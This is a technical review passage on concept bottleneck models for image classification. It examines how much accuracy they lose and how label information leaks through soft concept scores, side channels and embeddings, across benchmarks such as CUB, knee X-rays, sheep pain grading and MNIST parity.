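Missing concepts do not explain the difference in accuracy. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2023) reports that label predictors given the true concept values were right 99% of the time on CUB and 96% on OAI. Both datasets' concept lists are therefore close to complete for the labels that researchers use with them.

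In OAI this is partly by design. Radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade, and Koh and colleagues also adapted the task to the concepts. Except for joint space narrowing, the OAI's readers assessed the concepts only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work in marking the other concepts "absent" for all other patients. The concepts then could not separate most knees of grade 0 from those of grade 1, so the team merged the two grades. They also dropped eight concepts that were almost always absent, because including them made the bottleneck models less accurate. These choices are sensible, but they remove cases in which a bottleneck would have done worse.

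The concept labels also add more information for the X-rays than for CUB. Each X-ray has its own ten readings, which include details about that knee that the overall grade does not. In CUB, the species determines all 112 values, so the concept labels add nothing about an individual photograph. They can still help by showing which species share a feature, and this may be why the extra concept loss improved the black box.

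Concept errors also matter more for birds. A concept error of 0.034 means nearly four wrong attributes per photograph on average, and similar species may differ in only a few. By contrast, slightly misreading a bone spur should change the predicted grade only slightly.

Koh and colleagues also analysed a simple case in which a bottleneck should help. Suppose that the concepts are a linear function of d input values plus noise with variance σ_C², and that the label is a linear function of k concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². Excess error is the error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. With a large training set,

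excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

If there are a tenth as many concepts as inputs and the two kinds of noise are equal, the bound is 0.55. If the concepts have only a tenth of the label's noise variance, it falls to 0.18. Clean concept labels thus let the model learn from fewer examples. The OAI results fit this, since a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the standard model. But the analysis assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, so it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy a model would lose if its list of concepts were incomplete.

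Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy on CUB, reducing label error from 0.243 to 0.199, but it barely improved the concept predictions, whose error fell from 0.034 to 0.031. Some of the gain may therefore come from how the scores vary among birds with the same attribute. The label predictor in this model receives logits, which are unbounded scores that have not been converted to probabilities. When Koh and colleagues passed on probabilities instead, label error rose from 0.199 to 0.224. They suspect that the conversion makes training harder. It also shrinks the differences between confident scores, so that logits of 4 and 8 become probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997.

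On CUB, lowering λ brings label error closer to that of the black box but makes the concept predictions worse. On OAI, Koh and colleagues found little conflict between predicting the label well and predicting the concepts well. In the experiments in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), joint models with λ above about 10 often learned the label poorly, and the useful range of λ depended on the kind of model.

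The ranking can also reverse when the test images differ from the training images. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path, then shuffled the pairings in the test images. The standard model misclassified 62.7% of these images, compared with 48.2% for the independent and joint bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottlenecks were less likely to associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues do not expect bottlenecks to have this advantage with every set of concepts or every change in the images.

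### Adding a side channel

The simplest way to recover lost accuracy is to add a side channel of units without concept labels, which training can use for anything that reduces error in the final prediction.

Zabounidis and colleagues tested side channels of up to 64 units. One task uses CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures of 100 kinds of object, sorted into 20 groups of five. The only concepts are the groups, so even perfect concept predictions leave five possible classes and cap accuracy at 20%. They also trained models on CUB, both with the usual majority-vote labels and with the workers' original labels for each photograph.

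To see whether the concepts or the side channel carried the information, they replaced an image's concept values with those of another randomly chosen image, and then did the same with its side-channel values. The table gives accuracies for a plain side channel.

| Task | Bottleneck alone | With side channel | Concepts randomised | Side channel randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11% | 60% | 59% | 2% |
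| CUB, original labels | 47% | 76% | 74% | 2% |
| CUB, majority vote | 75% | 79% | 75% | 4% |
| OAI | 69% | 72% | 67% | 46% |

The side channel closed large accuracy gaps, but the models then made little use of the concepts. On CUB with majority-vote labels, predicting species from the concepts alone gave 75% accuracy. Yet randomising the concepts lowered the side-channel model's accuracy by only 4 points, because the side channel had learned to identify the species almost by itself.

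Zabounidis and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising any statistical dependence between the concepts and the side channel, measured as mutual information. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed at 60%, but randomising the concepts reduced it to 8%, so the model now needed both the concepts and the side channel. On CUB with majority-vote labels, accuracy dropped from 79% to 76%, only one point above the plain bottleneck. A side channel can therefore supplement an incomplete concept list without replacing it, but on CUB, where the list is nearly complete, much of the gain came from bypassing the concepts.

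Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a general measure of this reliance. They describe a side-channel model as

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c, z)

where z is the content of the side channel and the sum runs over the possible values of c and z. Replacing p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that ignores the image, such as its average over the training data, leaves the concepts as the only route from image to label. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the predicted label stays the same after this replacement. A score of 0.6 means that 40% of predictions change. Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, and that adding a penalty for disagreement between the two modes reduced this reliance.

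They also point out that a side channel can raise accuracy even when no concept is missing. Suppose the label is "exactly one of these two concepts is present" (XOR). No linear label predictor can compute this from the two concept values, so a model with a linear predictor needs the side channel to get the label right. An accuracy gain therefore does not prove that the concept list was incomplete. A more flexible label predictor might have achieved the same gain without a side channel, although its reasoning would be harder to follow.

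### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept more room in the bottleneck instead of adding units that belong to no concept. A concept embedding model (CEM) works as follows:

1. A network turns the image into a list of hidden values h.
2. For each concept, two small layers turn h into two vectors. One, c⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, c⁻, represents it as absent.
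3. A scoring layer reads both vectors and predicts the probability p that the concept is present.
4. The model mixes the vectors in proportion to that probability: c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.
5. A linear label predictor reads the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

Training minimises a weighted sum of label and concept losses, as in a joint bottleneck. For CUB, each of the 112 concepts has a vector of 16 numbers, so the label predictor receives 1,792 values instead of 112.

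A person can correct a concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which passes on only c⁺ or c⁻, respectively. To prepare the model for such corrections, training replaces each p with the concept's true value with probability 0.25. When p is replaced, the label loss adjusts only the vector for the concept's true state.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared CEMs with a black box and with three kinds of jointly trained bottleneck on five tasks. The label predictor was always a single linear layer. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

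| Task | Black box | Hard bottleneck | Soft bottleneck | Soft with side channel | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

CEMs matched the black box on the three synthetic tasks and beat it on both photograph datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that a CEM is the first concept-based model that doesn't have to compromise between accuracy, interpretability and the ability to respond to corrections.

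The synthetic tasks support this less strongly than the figures suggest. In the XOR task, the two concepts fully determine the label, and the ordinary bottlenecks failed because a linear layer cannot compute XOR. A small non-linear label predictor could.

In the Dot task, the label is whether two random arrows point in broadly the same direction, and the concepts compare each arrow with a fixed reference direction. The best rule for combining the true concept values is right 75% of the time, but it is again a form of XOR, which a linear label predictor cannot represent. So about 27 points of the 49-point gap between the bottlenecks and the CEM come from the linear predictor, and the rest come from information missing from the concepts.

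The Trigonometry task shows a different problem. Its label is whether the sum of two hidden numbers is positive, and the concepts record only the sign of each number. Two matching signs determine the label, but if the signs differ, the sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the true concept values allow at most 75% accuracy. The hard bottleneck scored close to that. The soft bottleneck reached 98.4% and matched the black box. It could do this only if its scores also reflected how large the numbers were, which the concept labels do not record.

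On the photographs, the black box was trained without concept labels. In the CelebA task, the label combines eight facial attributes into 256 classes, and the concept-based models received six of those attributes as concepts. The bottleneck with a side channel did about as well as the CEM, and both beat the black box. Koh and colleagues' results suggest that a black box with an extra concept loss might have closed some of that gap, but the comparison did not include one. The CUB black box was also weaker than Koh and colleagues' standard model, which used a different network and got 82.5% of species right. The CEM's 77.1% therefore beat its own baseline but did not beat the best black box known at the time.

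The evidence for interpretability came mainly from a "concept alignment score", which measures whether images with similar vectors for a concept also share its true label. CEMs had the highest score on CUB, 86.1 against about 81 for the ordinary bottlenecks. But the black box scored 82.1 without any concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because many attributes belong to only a few species, so a layer that sorts birds by species also groups them by attribute. A high score on CUB can therefore reflect how well a model separates species.

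Some of the CEM's other results suggest the same thing. Birds with similar "white wings" vectors tended to belong to the same species. When the CEM was trained with only 28 of the 112 attributes, chosen at random, its accuracy was 76.8%, almost the same as with all of them, while ordinary bottlenecks lost more. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues present this as an advantage because people need to collect fewer labels. It also means that the model's accuracy depends little on which concepts are labelled. Parisini and colleagues argue that the trade-off still applies to CEMs, and that they favour accuracy because their vectors can carry a lot of information about the class label.

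### The cost of a bottleneck on sheep faces

Papers use different networks and training budgets, which makes it hard to compare how much accuracy concept bottlenecks lose across papers. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) avoid this problem in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* by training several models on one small dataset under the same conditions. The task is to grade pain in 484 photographs of sheep as none, moderate or severe.

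Veterinary scorers judge pain from the ears, eyes and nose. The bottleneck follows their scale and assigns each part to one of several states, such as "ear rotated" or "eye partly closed", with eight states in total. The label predictor is linear and takes only the eight state scores as input. The concepts had direct supervision because annotators had labelled the state of each part.

Because about 69% of the sheep show no pain, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán use Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

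κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Always answering "no pain" gives 0, and perfect grading gives 1. The table shows averages over five splits of the data, with standard deviations.

| Model | κ | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder with no concepts | 0.609 ± 0.046 | – |
| Encoder that also attends to descriptions of the states | 0.578 ± 0.084 | – |
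| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 ± 0.077 | 0.801 |
| Concept bottleneck, each part scored separately | 0.446 ± 0.091 | 0.911 |
| Concept bottleneck without concept labels | 0.528 ± 0.104 | 0.109 |

The bottleneck model's κ was 0.085 lower than the plain encoder's and 0.054 lower than that of the model with descriptions. Deleting a description barely changed the output of the model with descriptions, so the descriptions were not influencing its predictions. Showing which descriptions it attends to therefore only appears to explain those predictions. The spreads in κ overlap and only 24 photographs show severe pain, so the sizes of the differences between the models are uncertain.

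The accuracy loss also depends on how strictly each concept describes its own part of the face. The main bottleneck shares information between the parts before it scores them, so its "eye" score partly reflects the ears and nose. Scoring each part separately raised concept accuracy from 0.801 to 0.911 but lowered κ to 0.446, which almost doubled the loss relative to the plain encoder, to 0.163.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán also warn against judging the concepts by one pooled accuracy. The main bottleneck scored 0.801, but always naming the most common state for each part would score 0.869. Pooling also hides large differences between states. The model found 97.5% of flat ears and open eyes, which are normal and very common. It missed many signs of pain, finding 58.7% of partly closed eyes, 52.5% of rotated ears and 32.4% of flipped ears. These rates are still well above each state's share of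 the data, so the model had learned something about the signs of pain.

The nose scores were much worse. The model recognised only 24.3% of relaxed noses, although these make up 89% of the nose labels. The most severe nose state occurs once in the dataset, and the model missed it. Yet in a sample of twelve test photographs, it assigned that state to six of the eleven noses, all of them relaxed. The label predictor had learned to associate a high score for this state with the absence of pain, so the score was useful for grading even though it did not identify the severe nose state.

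Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán recommend reporting the share of each concept's examples that the model finds, along with the average over concepts. That average was 0.563 for the bottleneck and 0.429 for a baseline that always predicts each concept's more common state. These figures would still be incomplete without a count of false alarms, as the nose scores show.

### Equal accuracy from different information

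The last row of the sheep table shows that label accuracy is a poor measure of whether a bottleneck has learned its concepts. Without concept labels, the bottleneck graded pain as well as it did with them, but its concept accuracy fell to 0.109. The label predictor still received only eight named scores, but they no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

Comparing models on concept accuracy as well as label accuracy still does not show whether a bottleneck predicts labels from the concepts alone. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on synthetic pictures of shapes, setting the weight on concept supervision, λ, to 0.1 in one and 0.01 in the other. Both predicted every concept and every label almost perfectly. When the team replaced the predicted concept scores with the true concept values, the model with the lower λ was 67 points less accurate than a label predictor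 trained on those values, while the other model was no less accurate. The model with the lower λ had relied on details of its concept scores that the true values lack.

Real images show a similar pattern. On a set of skin lesion images, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports 69.0% accuracy for a bottleneck with clinicians' concept labels and 69.7% for one with labels from an image-and-text model. Correcting all the concepts raised accuracy to 83.8% with the clinicians' labels but lowered it to 68.8% with the automatic ones.

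Even meaningless concepts can support high accuracy. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got more than 85% on a 100-class image task using random strings of letters as concepts. Their concept encoder and label predictor were both linear, so together they could act as a single linear classifier on the image features. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes another way this happens on CUB, with a method that assigns each concept to certain species and checks for it only in photographs of those species. The resulting concept labels reveal the species whatever the concept is, and models using random words as concepts matched black-box accuracy with only one or two concepts per prediction. Checking every concept on every photograph lowered accuracy substantially for both real and random words, and the usual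 accuracy gap between bottlenecks and black boxes returned.

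## Controlled experiments that expose leaked information

For most real images, nobody knows how accurately the true concepts alone could predict the label, so researchers cannot easily tell how much of a bottleneck's accuracy comes from other information. They have therefore built tasks where they can calculate the highest accuracy the true concepts allow. If that is at most 50% and a model that receives only concept scores reaches 69%, the scores must carry information that the true concepts lack.

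### Bottlenecks with one concept

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, set such a limit for the OAI knee X-rays by giving each bottleneck only one of the ten clinical concepts. They compared each bottleneck model with a "concept oracle", which predicts the severity grade from the true value of the same concept. The table gives the typical error in the predicted grade.

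| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint bottleneck with one concept did nearly as well as one with all ten. When that concept was the tenth, the error was 0.44, about the same as for Koh and colleagues' black box, compared with 0.80 for the oracle. One unit is enough because the grade is a single number, which the unit can encode while still being labeled as the concept.

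The experiment probably gave the label more influence than usual. Margeloiu and colleagues kept λ at 1, the value Koh and colleagues used with ten concepts, so the total weight on concept errors was about a tenth as large. They acknowledge that the results depend on λ.

They consider the sequential bottlenecks similar to the oracle. But these bottlenecks had lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by as much as 0.09, while results varied by less than 0.01 between runs. This hints at some leakage even when the label has no influence on the encoder.

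The team also made saliency maps for the concept scores in CUB. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not pick out the legs. This happened in both joint and independent bottlenecks, so joint training was not the cause. With class-level labels, an encoder can predict the wing pattern from anything that identifies the species.

Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Hiding part of the image is a more direct test. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment by Raman and colleagues in which models still gave values for concepts that a mask completely covered.

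### Predicting parity from two absent digits

Joint training rewards the encoder for passing on information about the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed that reward in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* and still found leakage. Their task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image set, as odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the team removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images.

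Both concepts were therefore absent from every image. Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a classifier given the true concept values could reach only 50% accuracy. A sequential bottleneck, whose label predictor received the predicted probabilities of the two concepts, reached 69%.

The explanation lies in how a classifier produces a probability. Its last layer computes a weighted sum t of the hidden values, which is proportional to the distance from the decision boundary, with a sign for the side. It then converts t to a probability:

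p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

An image with t = −2 gets a probability of 0.119, and one with t = −4 gets 0.018. Both count as "not a 4", but the second is further from the boundary. If even digits tend to lie further from it than odd ones, a label predictor can use a cut-off of 0.05 to help tell them apart. This can happen even if the encoder gets no information about parity in training.

Mahinpei and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main direction of variation in the images, then checked this explanation against it. An image's position along that direction had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score. That position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy, so a score that follows it even roughly is useful for predicting parity.

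*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows the same mechanism with four clusters of points on a plane, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two clusters, while the label alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 from bottom to top, so knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the label. But an encoder that separates the upper clusters from the lower ones gives higher scores to higher points, and a point's height reveals its label. A simple classifier that received only this score was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% when the score was rounded to 0 or 1.

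The amount of leakage also depends on the encoder's design. In another synthetic task, Mahinpei and colleagues used three mutually exclusive concepts whose true values predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. Using predicted concept scores instead raised accuracy to 95.9% when the encoder's outputs were unbounded and to 89.5% when a sigmoid function restricted them to between 0 and 1. The concepts were the same in both cases, so a bottleneck's accuracy is a poor measure of how relevant its concepts are to the label.

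### Leaving out one concept of three

The parity task is extreme because its concepts are useless. Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task where the concepts matter but one is missing. Each example comes from three independent random numbers, x, y and z, and the label is positive if at least two of them are positive. The model receives seven non-linear functions of these numbers, and the three concepts are whether x, y and z are each positive.

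Suppose the model has only the first two concepts. If they agree, they determine the label. If they differ, which happens half the time, the label depends on z and the model has to guess. The best possible accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 75%. (Mahinpei and colleagues give the maximum as about 83%, which is a slip. Their own network reached 75% with the true values.)

By the same reasoning, the best possible AUC is 0.75 + 0.25/2 = 0.875. A random positive example and a random negative one both have differing concepts a quarter of the time, and then they tie. Otherwise, the positive example ranks higher.

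A joint bottleneck with these two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. To find the missing information, the team measured how well each named unit ranked examples by each concept. The concepts are independent, so a pure unit should have an AUC of about 0.5 for every concept except its own.

| Bottleneck | Own concept | The other of x and y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts | above 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.66 |
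| Only x and y | 0.97 to 0.98 | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.74 to 0.75 |
| Only x and y, with a spare unit | above 0.999 | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.68 to 0.69 |

The table covers the units for x and y. These units carried more information about z when it was missing from the concept list. They were also impure when the list was complete, probably because joint training favours scores that reflect the label, and the label depends on all three numbers.

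### Random concepts

Information can leak through distance even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and defined each concept by a random flat boundary through the space of pixel values. An image has the concept if it falls on a given side of the boundary. They then predicted parity from the hard concept labels and, separately, from an encoder's soft scores.

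| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. Soft scores therefore came fairly close to conveying all the useful information in the image, and even hard labels allowed much better predictions than guessing.

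The choice of boundaries may have helped the random concepts distinguish even digits from odd ones. The team sampled every pixel weight between 0 and 1, so each concept mostly measured how much ink the digit contained. Zeros and sixes usually have more ink than ones and sevens, so the amount of ink helps separate even from odd. Random concepts might do less well on a task where total ink is uninformative.

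Theory also gives a reason to expect the soft result. A set of d numbers can be recovered from d linearly independent weighted sums of them, so enough linear concept scores preserve all the information in the hidden values. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a version of this for classification. If a linear classifier can separate the labels using d hidden values, a number of random concepts proportional to d will, with high probability, keep the labels separable.

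### Whitened concepts still predict one another

Concept whitening removes correlations between the axes of a layer. Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether this stops one concept's axis from carrying information about another. They trained a whitened network to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4, aligning one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and leaving the concept "is a 3" out of training.

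They then trained a small network to predict each of the three concepts from the output of a single axis. It was more than 95% accurate for every concept on every axis, including the unaligned axes. Always answering "absent" would be only about 83% accurate, since each digit makes up roughly a sixth of the images. These results come from one training run, which the team chose because both aligned axes had AUCs above 0.9. Most runs aligned only one axis well.

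The leakage occurs partly because an axis in an image network produces a map of responses. The usual purity checks reduce this map to one number, but later layers can use the full map. The number may show only whether the digit is a 1, while the pattern of responses shows which digit it is if it isn't a 1.

The other reason is that uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. Suppose u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and v = u². The correlation between u and v is zero, because v is the same when u is −1 as when it is 1. Yet u determines v exactly. Correlation measures only the linear part of a relationship, which is the only part whitening removes.

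The weights in the final layer were misleading too. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for deciding whether a digit is less than 4, but their axes had weights of 0.874 and 0.056. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest minimising mutual information instead, which also captures non-linear dependence. Minimising it makes sense only for concepts that are independent.

### Separate training and spare units

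Training the encoder without the label reduces leakage, judging by the gap between joint and sequential bottlenecks in the single-concept experiment, but the parity test shows that some leakage remains. In Koh and colleagues' experiments on CUB, training this way also lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

Independent training goes further because it trains the label predictor on true concept values, so the predictor can't learn to use the extra information that the scores can still carry. In the parity task, such a predictor would receive the same two zeros for every training image and could only guess.

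The accuracy loss is large when important concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports 47.6% accuracy for an independent bottleneck trained on CUB with only 22 concepts. Adding 500 unlabelled units raised accuracy to 73.3% and left concept AUC almost unchanged.

Spare units can encode information that the named units are not meant to carry, but training does not ensure that they do. In the task with x, y and z, adding a spare unit lowered the AUC for z in the named units only from about 0.75 to 0.69, so they still leaked z. The spare unit's own AUC for z averaged 0.4 and varied by 0.4 between runs. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it did not consistently align with z. However, an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the ranking is reversed. Training does not fix the sign of an unlabelled unit,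 so the spare unit may have captured z in many of the runs.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary when concepts are missing, and that it can be benign. His model is also penalized for label errors it makes when every named concept is set to its true value, which encourages the label predictor to keep using those concepts. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in this model with the five largest in the independent bottleneck. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two independent bottlenecks. Without the penalty, 2.0 matched.

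This is good evidence that the named concepts still matter to the prediction, but it doesn't show whether their scores are pure. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) also proved that the proposed conditions for benign leakage do not guarantee that correcting a concept helps. In their experiments, the penalty reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts, but did not reliably prevent harm from correcting only some.

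### Rounding, and averaging rounded votes

Rounding each score to "present" or "absent" removes the distance information, but it also removes any sign of the encoder's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep the uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, and their method keeps it on at prediction time. The encoder processes the same image many times, rounds its score each time and passes on the average. If 70 out of 100 rounded scores are "present", the final score is 0.7. Images far from the boundary get the same rounded score every time, so the average doesn't reveal their exact distance.

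The table gives label accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues used the digits 3 and 4 as the concepts in their parity tasks.

| Task | Soft | Rounded | Average of rounded votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Parity, no 3s or 4s | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Parity, all digits | 64.2% | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| Overlapping clusters | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

With all digits present, the true concepts determine parity only for the 3s and 4s, about a fifth of the images, and the model must guess the rest. That allows about 60% accuracy, which both rounded versions achieved. Averaging the probabilities without rounding them first did not stop the leakage, as accuracy on parity without 3s or 4s stayed at 64.9%.

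In the last task, the concept is impossible to determine in images with one label and clear in images with the other, so the model can predict the label from its uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues count the 95.2% as a success because the model uses its uncertainty properly. But the true concept value does not help predict the label in this task, so under the usual definition this is also leakage. Their method removes information about how far an image is from the boundary when it is far away, but keeps information about ambiguity near the boundary. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the user wants the score to express confidence.

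Even after rounding, many concepts together can still describe an image in detail, as the random concepts did, and in CUB the combination of class-level attributes identifies the species. Rounding also turns a slight mistake by the encoder into a complete one. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, a hard bottleneck cannot recover from such errors unless a person corrects them.

### Hard concepts that depend on each other

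Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez tried to make hard bottlenecks as accurate as soft ones in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They attribute the accuracy gap to missing concepts and to encoders that predict each concept separately. For an unclear image, such an encoder might give "fur" and "scales" a probability of 0.5 each. Sampling the two independently would produce an animal with both fur and scales a quarter of the time.

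The autoregressive encoder predicts the concepts one at a time, using the image and the concept values already sampled. If "fur" has been sampled as present, the encoder can give "scales" a very low probability. The model samples 200 sets of yes-or-no concept values for each image and averages the resulting label predictions.

They tested it on CUB and on hospital records, where the task is to predict a patient's early warning score from vital signs. The hospital concepts include "severe fever" and "mild hypotension". Concept accuracy here is the share of cases in which every concept is predicted correctly.

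| Model | CUB: label | CUB: all concepts | Hospital: label | Hospital: all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% | 47.6% | 38.7% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 82.7% | 47.9% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| Hard | 79.5% | 68.0% | 46.6% | 38.7% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.7% | 81.4% | 48.5% | 41.0% |

The autoregressive model came within one point of the best soft model on CUB and slightly beat it on the hospital data. But it took about five times as long to train as a soft bottleneck on CUB and seven times as long on the hospital data, based on the reported times and numbers of training passes.

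Leakage, which Havasi and colleagues blame for the soft models' low concept accuracy, cannot be the whole explanation on CUB. A soft bottleneck with independent training, in which the label never affects the encoder, got all the concepts right only 48.1% of the time. The hard model's encoder trained for 150 passes instead of 60, which may account for much of its advantage. The hard models also had a more flexible label predictor.

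The autoregressive model's concept and label accuracies on CUB are almost identical, as one would expect if the encoder recognises the species and then lists its attributes. Using hard concept values does not prevent an encoder from doing this.

To compensate for missing concepts, the team added a side channel of yes-or-no units, 100 of them for CUB. A small extra network can estimate these units from the named concepts alone, which lets a user switch the side channel off. The model matched the accuracy of a soft joint bottleneck trained on the same incomplete list when the side channel was on, but only that of a hard bottleneck without a side channel when it was off. Users can therefore see how much accuracy the extra information adds, although the units have no names. This check is useful because a side channel can also duplicate the named concepts, as Zabounidis and colleagues found.

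### Rejecting unfamiliar images

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) treat leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. A GlanceNet learns to classify each image and to reconstruct it from latent variables. Only the latent variables that represent named concepts reach the label predictor. Training also gives each class a typical point in the concept space. The model rejects an image if the reconstruction is poor or if the image's concept values lie far from every typical point.

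Their parity test differs from the original because the encoder trained only on 4s and 5s and then processed the other digits. They measured leakage as twice the difference between accuracy and 50%, so 0% means the predictions were no better than guessing and 100% means they were all correct.

An ordinary bottleneck had 28% leakage, which corresponds to 64% accuracy. The GlanceNet had about 2%, but it rejected around 85% of the test images, which were then labeled at random. Without the rejection step, its leakage was about 30%. Random labels for 85% of the images would alone cut that to 4.5%, so rejection explains nearly all of the improvement.

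A second test had similar results. The label depended on an object's position, which hardly changed in the training images. Leakage was 80% for the ordinary bottleneck and 98% for the GlanceNet without rejection. With rejection, leakage was negligible because the model rejected almost every test image.

It makes sense for a model to reject an image unlike any in its training data, but this does not prevent leakage on familiar images. In the task with x, y and z, for example, the test examples resemble the training examples, so there would be little reason to reject them. The thresholds also exclude about 5% of ordinary training images. On tasks where the test images resembled the training images, GlanceNets were about as accurate as ordinary bottlenecks in 14 of 15 comparisons, and their hidden values matched the true properties of the images better in 13. *Interpretability is in the Mind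 of the Beholder* (2023) notes that GlanceNets still need a moderate number of concept labels.

### How far the results carry over

A constructed task can prove that leakage is possible and show how it works, but it can't measure how much leakage a bird or X-ray model has. Removing every 4 and 5, or allowing only one concept, creates conditions that are unusually favorable to leakage. Changing only the encoder's output function also moved accuracy by more than six points.

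*Measuring What Matters* takes an intermediate approach, using larger synthetic datasets in which researchers can vary one condition at a time. It argues that a finding should transfer to a real task if the task shares the mechanism behind the finding. One dataset contains pictures of robots whose type depends on their body parts according to a known rule.

In one experiment, researchers trained bottleneck models on concept labels from an image-and-text model, then rounded the bottleneck models' concept scores to 0 or 1. Rounding left every yes-or-no concept prediction unchanged, but accuracy dropped about as much as when the researchers inserted the true values. They conclude that the models relied on leakage. Some of the drop could also come from giving the label predictor rounded values after training it on continuous ones. The check doesn't require true concept labels, so it also works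 on real images, and the researchers saw a similar drop on two real datasets.

Another experiment tested separately whether extra information was present and whether it was usable. The concept list named only the six foot types in the training images, while 40% of the test robots had one of four other types. The label depended on whether a foot was flat or pointed. A probe trained on robots with the new feet recovered this from a concept embedding model's vectors with 99% accuracy. Probes trained on robots with the familiar feet were 30% to 90% accurate on the new ones. The vectors contained the missing concept, but in a form that a label predictor trained on the familiar robots could not reliably use.

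## Formal definitions of leakage and the scores that measure it

A model must be leaking if its accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts alone, but this comparison does not show which concept scores carry the extra information or how much. Researchers have therefore defined leakage in terms of information and proposed several scores that estimate it from a trained model's outputs. These leakage scores measure different things and sometimes rank the same models differently.

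### Leakage in bits

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of 1 bit. A bird that is equally likely to belong to any of 200 species has an entropy of log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

Here H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once A is known. Mutual information is zero only when A and Y are independent. In the earlier example of v = u², the correlation is zero but the mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is the entire uncertainty about v.

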